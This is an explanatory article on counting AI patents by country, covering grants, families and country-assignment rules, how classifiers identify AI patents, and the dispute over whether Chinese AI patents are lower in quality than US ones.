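# AI patents by country: the counts, China's lead and the dispute over quality

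## AI patent counts by country and what they count

Governments, researchers and journalists often compare countries in artificial intelligence (AI) by counting patents, and China is far ahead on most counts. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024. China accounted for 74.2% of them, the United States 12.1%, Europe 3% and India 0.4%.

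Other totals differ widely from this one. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, reports in *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) that more than 435,000 AI inventions were published in 2025 alone. Yet Thomas and Murdick (2020), in *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found only 155,770 from January 2000 to March 2020. Some of that gap is due to growth, but a good part of it comes from differences in what each organisation counts as one patent and in which year it counts it.

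### Applications, grants and families

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from filing, in exchange for a public description of how the invention works. Most patent offices keep an application confidential for 18 months and then publish it, whether or not they later grant a patent. An examiner checks that the invention is new, useful and not obvious to people in the field, and typically negotiates with the applicant over how much the patent may cover. If they agree, the office grants the patent, and only then can the owner enforce it.

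The time from filing to grant depends on the office. Thomas and Murdick explain that in 2020 the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) examined every application automatically and took just under two years on average. The China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA) examines an application only on request, and applicants have three years to ask. The time from filing to grant in China therefore ranged from less than two years to more than four. So a count of grants reflects inventive work from several years earlier, and a count of applications for the latest years includes many that no examiner has looked at yet.

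A patent is also valid only where the issuing office has authority, so a company that wants protection in China, the United States and Europe has to file in all three. To avoid counting the same invention three times, analysts group all the applications and patents that cover it, in any country, into a patent family. A family with filings in two or more jurisdictions is called an international patent family. WIPO treats these as the inventions that applicants think most valuable, since filing in each extra country costs money.

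Many countries, including China, Japan, South Korea and Germany but not the United States, issue utility models as well as ordinary "invention patents". In China, utility models last ten years, cost less and go through a lighter examination. They outnumber invention patents there overall but add little to the AI patent count. Thomas and Murdick put their share of Chinese AI patents at around 3%. A Chinese utility model must protect something with a physical shape and structure, which rules out software.

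### One invention, several nationalities

Suppose researchers in Bangalore, working for a US company, find a better way to train speech recognition software. The company files at the USPTO in January 2021 and at CNIPA and the European Patent Office later that year. The invention becomes public in mid-2022. CNIPA grants a patent in 2023, the USPTO in 2024 and the European office in 2026. This one invention produces three applications, one patent family and three grants, each in a different year. If the European office had refused, there would be two grants but still one family.

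Which country the invention belongs to is a harder question, and the main counts answer it differently:

- Stanford HAI counts each family once and assigns it to the office that published the first grant. The Bangalore invention is Chinese.
- Thomas and Murdick go by the office of first filing, which makes it American.
- WIPO goes by inventor location, the country where the inventors have their addresses, so for WIPO it is Indian. If one member of the team lived in Canada it would count for Canada as well, and WIPO's country figures overlap slightly for this reason.

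Under the Stanford rule, when a company files the same invention at several offices, the country with the fastest examiners gets the credit.

Thomas and Murdick tested how much the choice of rule matters on 7,335 machine learning applications published in 2019. The country of first filing matched the owner's country in 85% of cases and the first inventor's country in 81%. The owner's and first inventor's countries matched in 81.5%. Switching rules therefore changes the country assigned to 15% to 19% of applications, and no rule is clearly the right one. That is much too few to overturn China's lead, but it can matter a lot for a country with a small total.

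India has about 530 granted AI patents for 2024 in Stanford HAI's chart, but 954 *international* AI patents in *International priority patent families granted, by technology and selected country or economy* (2026), from the US National Science Foundation's statistical centre, NCSES. International patents are only a part of a country's patents, so the NCSES number ought to be the smaller one. Both organisations use the European Patent Office's worldwide database, PATSTAT, and they count similar units. NCSES's *Priority patent families granted in artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy* (2026) counts families with a grant at any office, dated by their first grant. The big difference is that NCSES assigns patents to countries by inventor location, as it did in its earlier series for 2000–2022, *Worldwide utility patents in AI granted to inventors* (2024). The two organisations also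 search for AI patents in different ways, so the comparison is rough. The most likely explanation for the gap is that many Indian inventors work for companies that get their first grant elsewhere, as in the Bangalore example.

A fourth rule is to use the applicant's country. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of Europe's position in AI, did this for the AI Index's own patents by looking up the applicants in ORBIS, a commercial database of companies. For 2010–2023 it counted 220,463 patents for China, 80,371 for the United States, 38,054 for South Korea, 36,436 for Japan and 6,971 for Germany. The whole European Union had 16,689, less than half of Japan's number. ORBIS had no applicant for around 17% of the patents, which could change the order of South Korea and Japan, fewer than 2,000 apart, but not China's lead. China leads the United States by 2.7 to 1 in this count and by almost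 5 to 1 in the AI Index for 2023. The difference between the ratios doesn't isolate the effect of the country rule, because the 14 years include a long stretch when the United States was ahead.

### The first broad counts

WIPO made the first widely used count in its *Technology Trends 2019* report, finding nearly 340,000 AI inventions since the 1950s, over half of them published since 2013. A year later, Thomas and Murdick used a narrower version of WIPO's search, which is one reason they counted only 155,770 patent families. Those families contain 230,855 published applications and 56,677 granted patents.

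In the CSET data, offices around the world published ten times as many AI applications in 2019 as in 2013, while grants rose almost fourfold. China already had the most patent families, but applicants had filed three-quarters of them since 2017, and a much smaller share contained a granted patent than in the United States. Thomas and Murdick pointed out that the smaller share might simply reflect age, because the Chinese applications had had less time to get through examination.

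The primer's most striking percentages cover patents in every field of technology, not just AI. Between 2009 and 2019, invention patent applications at CNIPA rose from 241,000 to 1.4 million, which Thomas and Murdick describe as an increase of more than 500%. Applications at the USPTO rose from 456,000 to 621,000, or 35%. Domestic applicants filed almost 90% of the 2019 applications in China, compared with 48% in the United States.

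Nearly all applications at the Chinese office come from Chinese applicants, while about half of those at the American office (USPTO) come from abroad. Counting all AI patents at the USPTO as American inventions therefore overstates the American total considerably.

CSET still counts patent families, whether or not a patent has been granted. The website Our World in Data republishes CSET's current figures.

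### The AI Index series and its breaks

Journalists quote the AI Index more than any other count, but its long-term trend is not fully consistent because the source of its patent data changed. The data came from CSET through the 2024 edition, and Stanford HAI has compiled its own from PATSTAT since the 2025 edition. The table shows the figures side by side. The yearly shares before 2023 come from Visual Capitalist's *Charted*, which tabulated the 2025 edition's data.

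| Year of grant | Edition and data | Grants worldwide | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2024, CSET | – | – | 54.1% |
| 2010 | 2025, PATSTAT | 3,833 | 13.4% | 40.0% |
| 2014 | 2025, PATSTAT | – | 18.1% | 42.1% |
| 2015 | 2025, PATSTAT | – | 25.8% | 42.8% |
| 2017 | 2025, PATSTAT | – | 36.9% | 34.5% |
| 2022 | 2024, CSET | 62,264 | 61.1% | 20.9% |
| 2022 | 2025, PATSTAT | about 94,500 | 64.9% | 17.5% |
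| 2023 | 2025, PATSTAT | 122,511 | 69.7% | 14.2% |
| 2024 | 2026, PATSTAT | 131,121 | 74.2% | 12.1% |

The break is clearest in 2022. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* lists 62,264 grants for that year. The 2025 edition gives no total for 2022, but it reports 122,511 grants for 2023, up 29.6%, which implies about 94,500 for 2022. Switching databases therefore raised the 2022 count by about half. It also raised China's share by about four percentage points and lowered the American share by about three. For 2010, the American share differs by 14 points between the two editions. Comparing the 54.1% from one edition with the 12.1% from another therefore exaggerates the American decline.

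The PATSTAT series alone also shows a very large shift toward China. The American share peaked at 42.8% in 2015, China passed the United States in 2017, and by 2024 China had about six grants for every American one. The text of the 2026 edition describes China's share as rising over the past decade "from under 20%", which fits 2014 but not 2015, when it was already 25.8%.

An earlier break was much larger. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the world's AI patents will be granted in China* (2022), a public forecasting question, referred entrants to the 2022 edition's figures. The crowd gave a 73% probability to a Chinese share of at least 5% but below 7%. The 2024 edition put the share for the same year at 61.1%. No country's share of the world's patents grows tenfold in a year or two, so the underlying data must have changed. The forecasters had presumably extrapolated sensibly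 from numbers that missed most Chinese grants.

The 2024 edition has one thing that the later ones lack, a split between granted and ungranted filings. In 2022 there were 128,952 ungranted AI filings, twice the number of grants. China had about 35,300 grants and 80,500 ungranted filings; the United States had 12,100 and 15,100. On grants alone, then, China led by 2.9 to 1, and on all filings together by 4.3 to 1. That's a large difference for the same year, the same database and the same two countries. (The printed shares don't quite match these numbers either. Both fit a base of about 57,800 grants instead of 62,264, probably because some patents had no identifiable country.)

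In a smaller error, the 2026 edition credits the United States with 15,290 grants in 2024 in its text but 15,920 in its chart. The chart is almost certainly right, because its country figures add up to about 131,990, and 15,920 is 12.06% of that, exactly the share Stanford HAI prints. The text seems to swap two digits. The country figures exceed the world total by about 870 patents, probably because a small number of patent families still appear under more than one office, as Stanford HAI mentions in its appendix.

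Adjusting for population changes the ranking. Per 100,000 inhabitants, South Korea led in 2024 with 14.3 granted AI patents, followed by Luxembourg with 12.3, China with 7.0, the United States with 4.7 and Japan with 4.3. (The report's text mistakenly prints the first three figures as percentages.) South Korea also ranked first in the 2024 and 2025 editions, so it led both before and after the change of database. China is ahead of the United States in the 2024 figures but was behind it in the CSET data for 2022, with 2.5 per 100,000 against 4.2. Luxembourg's second place means little because it has fewer than 700,000 people, so about 80 grants are enough to put it there. Patents are assigned to the country whose office first granted them, so these rates can include patents owned by foreign companies.

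### Generative AI

WIPO's recent work focuses on generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or code. It counts each patent family in the year its first member is published, whether or not a patent has been granted, and assigns the family to a country by inventor location. Its 2024 report covered 2014 to 2023. Tom's Hardware's *China beat the U.S. in generative AI patents by 6-to-1* lists 38,210 families for China, 6,276 for the United States, 4,155 for South Korea, 3,409 for Japan and 1,350 for India.

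The 2026 update added more families in two years than the world had produced in those ten. WIPO counted 18,862 new families in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025, about 56,700 in total. Inventors in China accounted for more than 43,000 of them, or roughly three-quarters.

The timing illustrates the publication lag. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. With an 18-month delay, applications that companies filed in response would begin to appear around mid-2024, when the numbers rose sharply. Grants on those applications come later still, so the AI Index total for 2024 reflects little of the generative AI boom, even though it looks current.

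The American trend differs here too. US families rose from about 1,185 in 2023 to over 4,380 in 2025, which raised the American share of the world total from around 8% to nearly 12%. US families grew by 92% a year over that period, compared with 64% for China. In the AI Index, the American share was still falling in 2024. Both findings can be true, because the rise is in recent filings in a single branch of AI and the fall is in grants across the whole field. The American share of grants may level off once the newer applications are examined, depending on how many succeed.

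A single company can also greatly change a small national total. Japan's count rose from 398 patent families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, overtaking South Korea's, and SoftBank alone owns nearly 3,000 of the new families.

### Why 435,000 and 131,000 can both be right

WIPO's figure of more than 435,000 AI families in 2025 is over three times Stanford's 131,121 grants in 2024. The main difference is that WIPO counts a family when it is first published, while Stanford counts it when a patent is granted. Nearly every application is published unless the applicant withdraws it early, but many are never granted or are still pending. Both organisations count families, so multiple filings of the same invention don't explain the gap.

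Part of the gap between the two counts comes from timing. The inventions in WIPO's 2025 figure mostly date from filings in 2023 and 2024, while the patents granted in 2024 go back to applications from perhaps 2020 to 2023, when there were far fewer. According to WIPO, the roughly 14,000 generative AI families in 2023 made up 6.1% of all AI families, which implies a total of about 230,000. By 2025 that total had nearly doubled. The two organisations also define AI differently, which probably explains some of the remaining gap, but it is hard to say how much.

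To find the share of AI applications that succeed, one has to follow the applications from a single year until the patent office has decided on each. Dividing grants by publications gives about 30%, but this is not a success rate, because the two counts cover applications filed in different periods.

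## How patents are identified as AI

Neither the USPTO nor CNIPA has an official category for AI patents, so anyone counting them has to decide which patents qualify. WIPO, CSET and the OECD search for keywords and classification codes, while the USPTO trains a machine learning model on examples. When USPTO staff ran both their model and WIPO's search on US patent documents, the model counted more than four times as many AI documents as the search did.

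### Searching by keyword and code

Patent offices give every patent one or more codes for its subject. G10L15, for instance, covers speech recognition, and G06N3 covers computer systems based on biological models, which include neural networks. WIPO's 2019 search uses a long list of such codes, along with a list of phrases to look for in a patent's title, abstract and claims (the part that defines what the owner can stop others from doing). The phrases include "machine learning", but also "logistic regression", a standard statistical method that many people wouldn't call AI.

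Thomas and Murdick use CSET's narrower version of this search and also sort the results by technique, function and field of use. A patent on controlling a self-driving car by voice can therefore appear under machine learning, speech processing and transportation.

A search like this is easy to run, works on patents from any country, and lets anyone see why it selected a patent. But it misses inventions that applicants describe in other words, and the codes go out of date. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) reports that patent offices had replaced many of the codes in the USPTO's own 2018 queries. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) tries to solve the problem of outdated codes. It also combines codes with keywords, but partly automates how they are chosen so that analysts can easily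 add new technologies such as generative AI. According to a summary by NRAT (2025), Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, the OECD applies the method mainly to international applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which are easier to compare across countries.

A patent can also be identified as AI if it cites scientific papers on AI. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Definitions with Patent Data* (2022) compares this method with a plain keyword list, WIPO's search and the USPTO's model.

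Precision and recall measure how well each of these methods works. Precision is the share of patents labelled AI that really are AI, and recall is the share of all AI patents that the method finds. A narrow search tends to have high precision and low recall, so most of what it finds is AI, but it misses many AI patents.

### The USPTO's classifier

Toole, Pairolero and colleagues (2020), in *Inventing AI*, took the other route and trained a model to recognise AI patents from their text. In 2021 the USPTO released an extended set of the model's labels as the Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD). The method has five steps:

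1. Define AI as eight component technologies: machine learning, computer vision, speech, natural language processing, knowledge processing, planning and control, evolutionary computation (methods that imitate natural selection) and AI hardware.
2. For each component, collect "seeds", patents that are almost certainly examples of it. The team mostly used patents on which several classification systems agreed. Machine learning had 959 seeds and evolutionary computation only 82.
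3. Collect "anti-seeds", patents that are almost certainly not examples. The team set aside everything connected to the seeds by family, citation or typical codes, which for machine learning meant about 532,000 documents. It then drew 15,000 at random from the rest.
4. Train a neural network for each component on the abstracts, claims and citations of the seeds and anti-seeds. For any document, the network gives a probability that it belongs to the component.
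5. Run all eight networks on every document and label it AI if at least one gives a probability of 50% or more.

Toole and colleagues ran this on 11.7 million US applications and patents from 1976 to early 2019, and the model labelled 10.8% of them AI. The definition is very broad, because a document counts if its abstract or claims describe the use of any AI component, even when the AI is not the new part of the invention. The model labelled about 769,000 documents as planning and control and 705,000 as knowledge processing, with a lot of overlap, but only 149,000 as machine learning. Researchers who want a definition closer to the current meaning of "AI" can use the machine learning labels alone.

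*Inventing AI* used these labels to trace how AI spread through US patenting. In 2018, 42.3% of the technology subclasses in the patent classification had at least two AI patents. The share drops to 21.7% if AI has to make up at least 5% of a subclass's patents. The share of inventors with AI patents also grew at the average organisation.

### How often the labels are right

To test the model, the team drew 368 documents at random from those it had not used for training. Two USPTO examiners with AI experience read each one, and another examiner settled disagreements. They judged 40 of the documents to be AI. The model flagged 37, including 15 of those 40, so its precision was 40.5% (15 of 37) and its recall 37.5% (15 of 40). With so few documents, both figures could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

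Accuracy, the share of all documents labelled correctly, is of little use here because only 11% of the documents were about AI. A model that never labelled anything as AI would have scored 89%, higher than the model's 87%.

The examiners found the task hard too. They agreed that 31 documents were AI and disagreed about 84. In 75 of those 84 cases the fifth examiner decided that the document was not AI. Measured against the final decisions, the examiners had a precision of 34.8% and a recall of 81.6%. (The precision figure is a little harsh, because Toole and colleagues counted two matching labels as one. If every label counts separately, it comes to about 49%.)

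Toole and colleagues also rebuilt WIPO's search and tried it on the same documents. It flagged only six as AI, four of them correctly, for a precision of 66.7% and a recall of 10%. Six documents are too few to say much about precision, but the recall is clearly low, partly because the examiners applied the USPTO's broad definition of AI. A search designed around a narrower definition was bound to miss many of the patents they accepted.

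A method with poor precision and recall can still give a good total, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. The number of correctly flagged patents can be worked out in two ways, which gives an equation:

true number of AI patents × recall = number flagged × precision

Suppose there are 1,000 real AI patents. The test scores then imply the following:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Real AI patents found | Patents flagged |
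|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AIPD | 40.5% | 37.5% | 375 | about 926 |
| WIPO search, rebuilt by the USPTO | 66.7% | 10.0% | 100 | about 150 |
| USPTO examiners | 34.8% | 81.6% | 816 | about 2,345 |

The original AIPD's total is only 7% too low, even though 551 of the 926 patents it labels as AI are not AI patents and it misses 625 that are. It's reasonable to use it to count US AI patents overall, but not to identify them individually. The total is close only because precision and recall happen to be nearly equal, so the same model could be far off in another country or in a period when inventors wrote about AI differently.

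### The 2023 version and its threshold

One likely cause of the errors is that the anti-seeds were so far from AI that the original model had little chance to learn where the boundary lies. For the 2023 version, which covers 15.4 million documents, Pairolero and colleagues added 1,147 documents near the boundary. They chose documents that a second model classified with the least confidence, and graduate students in AI at Florida International University labelled them. The team also added the examiners' labels from the earlier test and some newer seeds, and replaced the old way of representing words with BERT for Patents, a language model that accounts for each word's context.

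At the same 50% threshold, the new version labels about 50% more documents as AI than the original did. The two versions disagree on 55% of the 2.6 million documents up to 2020 that at least one of them labels as AI. In 42% of the disagreements about machine learning, one version gave a probability of at least 90% and the other gave 10% or less. A very high or very low probability from one of these models is therefore weak evidence that its label is correct.

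Pairolero and colleagues had people review some of the disagreements from 2019. In identifying whether a document was AI overall, the new version had 68.2% precision and 78.9% recall, against 50% and 21.1% for the original. These percentages come from only 30 documents. The new version did better on seven of the eight components and worse on AI hardware, perhaps because applicants often describe ordinary software as running on hardware.

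In a second review, three people each read 100 documents that the new version labelled AI and the original didn't, and they judged only 38.7% of them to be AI. One reviewer accepted 59% and another 20%. Since each had a random sample, most of that difference must come from how the reviewers judged. Many US applications describe data passing through programmable logic, and it is hard to say at what point that becomes AI.

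The new version has no overall score comparable to the original's 40.5% and 37.5%, because the team had used the 368 test documents for training. However, the new version's recall was higher than its precision in tests, so by the equation above its total is probably too high.

Raising the threshold lowers the count. The original version's precision and recall were equal at a threshold of 35%, so its count at that setting should be about right. To get the same count from the new version, Pairolero and colleagues had to raise its threshold to between 81% and 90%, depending on the years, and they suggest 86% as a compromise. A threshold of 93% reproduces the original's count at 50%. If that count is 100, the new version gives about 150 at 50% and between 100 and 150 at 86%. Even when the totals match, the two versions don't count the same documents.

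Even the adjusted totals far exceed those of a keyword search. At 35%, the original AIPD has nearly 150,000 US documents for 2020 alone, while CSET's keyword search found about 75,000 worldwide in 2019.

### A classifier for both countries

The AIPD covers only US documents, so it can't be used to compare countries. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that allows this comparison. They further trained PatentSBERTa, a language model already trained on patent text, on the AIPD's seeds and anti-seeds. They report 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall, against 40.5% and 37.5% for the original AIPD, and conclude that their classifier is much more reliable. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief from a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, repeats the comparison and describes the new classifier as "dramatically outperforming"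 the USPTO's.

These scores come from very different tests. Fang and colleagues tested their classifier on a held-back fifth of the seeds, which are almost certainly AI patents, and anti-seeds, which were chosen for having nothing to do with AI. The AIPD's scores come from the 368 documents in between, and examiners disagreed about many of these. The original model also does well on the easy documents, labelling 95.5% of seeds and only 3.6% of anti-seeds as AI, but it had trained on them.

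A fairer comparison uses the scores that Pairolero and colleagues report for the 2023 version on held-back examples, which include some of the boundary documents. For machine learning, the 2023 version had 83.1% precision and 93.5% recall, while the classifier from Fang and colleagues had 100% and 95.8%. For natural language processing, the 2023 version had 90.6% precision and 96.5% recall, while the newer classifier had 100% and 94.0%. The newer classifier is still ahead on precision, but by much less than the headline figures suggest, and it was tested on easier documents.

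The classifier's precision would also fall in ordinary use, because a fifth of the test examples were positive, whereas most AI components are much rarer among real patents. The published scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the negative examples. At the same error rates, if 200 of 10,000 patents belonged to a component, the classifier would find 183 of them but also flag about 70 others, so its precision would be 72%, down from 97% in the test. This assumes that the other 9,800 patents are all as easy to rule out as anti-seeds.

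The classifier may still be better than the USPTO's. Fang and colleagues took the patents that only one of the two methods labels AI and measured how closely each group is linked by citations to the patents that both label AI. Their measure compares actual citations with the number expected by chance. A group that makes up 10% of the available patents but receives 30% of the citations scores 3. The patents that only their classifier labels AI had stronger citation links to the agreed AI patents, and in most subfields they also used more similar vocabulary. This is evidence for their classifier, but patents score better on these measures if they resemble the most typical AI. A patent that applies machine learning to farm machinery might cite and read like other farm machinery patents. Running the classifier on the 368 documents would be a much better test.

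In *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, Wu, Min and colleagues also report "substantial performance limitations" in the widely used methods. They concentrated on cleaning up the training labels, and their models also outperform the USPTO's in their tests. They have released their labels as a dataset, AIPat, which they plan to keep updating.

Fang and colleagues had no hand-labelled Chinese patents to test the classifier against. They ran it on English versions of the abstracts and claims, then repeated the citation and vocabulary checks. Chinese patents that it labelled AI cited US AI patents more than other Chinese patents did, and their vocabulary was closer to that of US AI patents. The classifier also gave clearly separate probabilities to the AI and non-AI groups, but the high-confidence disagreements in the AIPD are a reason not to rely on that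 separation.

These checks show that the labels are much better than chance, but not how many are wrong. Even if only half the patents labeled AI were really AI, they would still cite AI patents more than the remaining patents do. The classifier's precision and recall on Chinese patents are therefore unknown. If they differ from those on US patents, the comparison between the countries is off by the factor in the equation above.

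### The effect on China's lead

Fang and colleagues count 183,302 AI patents granted in China in 2023 and 48,197 in the United States, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. The AI Index's ratio is 4.9 to 1 for the same year and about 6.1 to 1 for 2024. The sources differ more over the whole period from 2010 to 2023. Fang and colleagues find almost equal totals, 659,504 in the United States and 651,629 in China, while *Owning the Intelligence*, which counts by applicant's country, puts China ahead by 2.7 to 1. In Fang and colleagues' count, China passed the United States in 2020, three years later than in the AI Index.

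The broad definition is probably part of the explanation. In 2014 the classifier labelled 15% of US patents as AI but 3% of Chinese ones, so it adds many older American patents. By 2023 the shares were almost the same, at 21.2% for the US and 20.5% for China, so China's lead in AI patents that year came almost entirely from its lead in patents overall.

Another reason is that Fang and colleagues count patents by the office that granted them. Five of the ten largest owners of AI patents in their US data are Japanese or South Korean: Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba. All ten in their Chinese data are Chinese. In 2019, domestic applicants filed 48% of all patent applications in the United States and almost 90% in China. If the domestic shares of AI grants were similar, China's lead in domestic AI patents would be about 7 to 1.

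Their total for US patents may push the ratio in the opposite direction. They give 227,499 patents of all kinds for 2023, which looks low. Toole and colleagues covered 6.2 million US patents from 1976 to February 2019, and Fang and colleagues cover about 7.7 million up to the end of 2023, which implies an average of roughly 300,000 a year between those two dates. Either US grants fell steeply in 2023 or that year's data are incomplete. Fang and colleagues describe a decline in US patenting since 2020, but missing records would produce the same pattern. If the true total was 300,000 and the AI share was still 21.2%, there were about 63,600 US AI patents and the ratio falls from 3.8 to 2.9. Adjusting for foreign applicants as well would raise it to about 5.4, fairly close to the AI Index figure for that year.

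## Comparing the quality of Chinese and US AI patents

Many analysts accept that China has more AI patents but argue that American ones are better on average. Nobody can measure patent quality directly, so analysts look at how often later patents cite a patent, whether its owner pays to protect it abroad and how investors react when a patent office grants it. US patents score higher on all of these measures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the method, and each measure is also affected by factors that have little to do with quality.

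### Citations

A patent gains a forward citation when a later patent lists it as relevant, and analysts often treat a large number of forward citations as a sign of influence. Stanford HAI finds that US patents received 51.9% of all forward citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, while Chinese patents received 29.8%.

The 2026 AI Index compares the US share of AI patent citations with its share of AI patents, 12.1%. By these figures, the United States gets 4.3 times as many citations as its share of patents would suggest, and China, with 74.2% of patents, gets 0.4 times as many. The average US patent would then have 10.7 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. But the citations cover 15 years, while the patent shares cover only 2024, when China's share was at its highest.

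The gap shrinks a lot if the periods match. Fang and colleagues found almost equal totals for 2010–2023, about 660,000 US and 652,000 Chinese patents. Dividing the same citation shares by these totals gives a US lead of 1.7 to 1. This illustrates the effect of matching the periods, but it isn't a better estimate, because the citations and the patents come from different datasets, and Fang and colleagues define AI much more broadly.

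*Owning the Intelligence* allows a fairer comparison because it takes both citations and patents from the AI Index's data for 2010–2023. The 80,371 US patents have 1,147,971 citations, or 14.3 each, and the 220,463 Chinese patents have 651,202, or 3.0 each, so the average US patent has 4.8 times as many citations. These averages depend heavily on a small number of highly cited patents. Across all countries, an AI patent family has seven citations on average, but the median is two and the most cited family has 2,098.

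Chinese patents have also had less time to collect citations. In the data from Fang and colleagues, 28% of the Chinese AI patents granted in 2010–2023 date from 2023, compared with 7% of the American ones. Most AI patents get their first citation within two to three years, but they can keep collecting citations for years after that.

Analysts can correct for age by following patents from their publication date. For each month after publication, they take the patents that are at least that old and still uncited, and calculate the share that get a first citation. Multiplying the monthly chances of staying uncited gives the share that would have no citation after, say, ten years. A patent published a year ago counts only toward the first 12 months of the estimate. With this method, Stanford HAI estimates that 19% of US patents remain uncited after ten years, compared with 44% of Chinese, 42%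 of South Korean, 35% of European and 32% of Japanese patents. *Owning the Intelligence* found 15% for the United States and 37% for China with data up to 2023.

So age doesn't explain the whole gap. But the last years of the curve depend on patents from around 2014 and earlier, when China had few AI patents. The method assumes that newer patents will follow the same curve.

Differences in citation rules are harder to correct for. In the United States, applicants must tell the patent office about any earlier work they know to be relevant, and a court can refuse to enforce the patent if they deliberately hide it, so they tend to list many earlier works. Chinese applicants face no comparable penalty, and examiners supply most of the citations. AI patents are cited mostly by patents from the same country: 66% of the citations to US AI patents come from other US patents, and 91% of those to Chinese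 AI patents come from China. Chinese patents therefore get few citations partly because the patents most likely to cite them have short reference lists.

The citation table in *Owning the Intelligence* gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. Chinese patents made about 810,000 citations to AI patents from the United States, China, Japan, the EU and South Korea, and US patents made about 948,000. That is 3.7 citations per AI patent for China and 11.8 for the United States. If Chinese patents had cited at the American rate and divided their citations between countries in the same proportions as now, the US lead would fall from 4.8 to about 2. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because the citing patents can be in any field and the number of AI patents is only a proxy for the number of citing patents.

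Another way to deal with home bias is to count only citations from other countries' patents.

| Source of the citations | To US patents | To Chinese patents | US lead per patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 1,147,971 | 651,202 | 4.8 to 1 |
| The patent's own country | 759,316 | 590,617 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Japan, South Korea and the EU | 144,751 | 17,221 | 23 to 1 |

The last row has problems too, even though its citations come from third countries. Japanese and South Korean companies patent heavily in the United States, where they have to follow American citation rules. Most Chinese patents exist only in Chinese, so foreign applicants and examiners are less likely to find them. The age difference also affects this row. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain all of a 23 to 1 gap. At the least, Chinese AI patents have had little visible influence on inventors in other rich countries.

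An influential patent may also not be a good one. A citation can mean that an inventor built on the earlier patent, or only that an examiner thought the earlier patent limited what the new one could cover. Both Stanford HAI and *Owning the Intelligence* refer to a 2021 study by Higham and colleagues, which compared citations with other common measures of quality, including stock market reactions and whether owners keep paying to renew their patents. The study found that which patents counted as good mostly depended on the measure used.

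### Filing abroad

WIPO treats international patent families, which have filings in at least two jurisdictions, as a sign that applicants expect an invention to be commercially valuable. Only about 9% of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 were international, down from roughly 14% in 2023, although their number rose from 1,931 to 3,297.

WIPO does not separately report the shares of Chinese and US patents that are also filed abroad, but it says Chinese applicants file mostly at home. For AI as a whole, *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, a report by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, puts the share also filed abroad at 4% for patents first filed in China and 32% for those first filed in the United States. The figures date from 2024 or earlier. ITIF takes them as evidence that US patents are of "significantly higher quality".

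A difference this large can reverse the ranking. China had about six AI grants for every American one in 2024. If the ITIF percentages applied to those grants, 24 of every 600 Chinese patents would have a counterpart abroad, compared with 32 of every 100 American ones, giving the US a lead of about 1.3 to 1 in such patents.

WIPO points out that many generative AI patent families are young and that applicants often file at home first and add other countries later. But an applicant normally has only 12 months from the first filing to file abroad, or to make an international application that keeps the option open until about 30 months after the first filing. Later foreign filings can raise the 9% for 2025 somewhat, but they can't explain a low share among families that are already several years old.

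Many Chinese applicants have no use for a foreign patent. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited*, a 2025 study of AI in China, suggests that so many applications stay in China because researchers there are mainly interested in the domestic market. State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, owns 1,144 generative AI patent families. However good its software for managing the Chinese grid may be, a US patent on it would bring in little. The size of the home market can't be the whole explanation, since American companies also have a huge one and still file abroad far more often. Where a company expects to sell matters more, and the large American technology companies sell almost everywhere.

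Filing abroad is a reasonable measure of how many inventions compete internationally, but a poor measure of how good the technology is. The results also differ depending on whether one uses shares or totals. Across all fields, inventors in China filed roughly 68,600 international applications in 2022, passing the United States for the first time, according to Axios' *Patent applications from Chinese inventors pass U.S. for first time* (2024). In AI, ITIF cites a 2019 estimate of 11 international applications per million workers for the United States and one for China.

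### Subsidies and targets

For years, local governments in China paid applicants for filing patents, and officials had targets for the number of patents in their area. The payments were sometimes larger than the filing cost, so a company could sometimes make money from an application even if the invention was worthless. Fang and colleagues describe the concern that these subsidies and targets filled the patent system with inventions of little commercial value.

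If that happened, the average patent should have become less important as the numbers rose. In *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2025) tested this on all invention patents applied for in China from 1985 to 2019, in every field, not just AI. They used a language model to turn each patent's abstract and claims into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then tracked how the centre of each technical field moved from year to year. A patent scores highly if it points in the direction its field moved next, after allowing for other patents that might have pushed the field the same way.

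The average score of the important patents, those scoring above zero, fell steadily. Breakthrough patents, those with the very highest scores, kept increasing in number, but their growth slowed from 15–20% a year around 2000 to between a quarter and a third of that rate by the end of the period. Total Chinese patenting grew much faster, so breakthroughs became a smaller share of it.

This fits the critics' account but doesn't prove it. The average patent in 2005 shared its technical class with about 100 others from the same year, and by 2019 with about seven times as many. When more patents could explain the same movement in a field, each one gets a lower score, even if none is worse than before. Boeing and colleagues also note that innovation has slowed in other countries, and they don't separate that trend from the effect of Chinese policy. Their data end in 2019 and so exclude most of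 China's AI patents.

China has since changed the incentives. In January 2021 CNIPA told local governments to end subsidies for patent applications by the middle of that year and to phase out subsidies for granted patents by 2025. The five-year plan for 2016–2020 set a target of 12 invention patents per 10,000 people, and the plan for 2021–2025 changed this to 12 "high-value" ones. A patent can count as high-value if, for example, its owner has also patented the invention abroad, has kept the patent in force for more than ten years, or if it belongs to a strategic emerging industry. Those industries include AI, so the new target does little to discourage weak AI patents. Since it rewards filing abroad, it may also make foreign filings a less reliable sign of quality.

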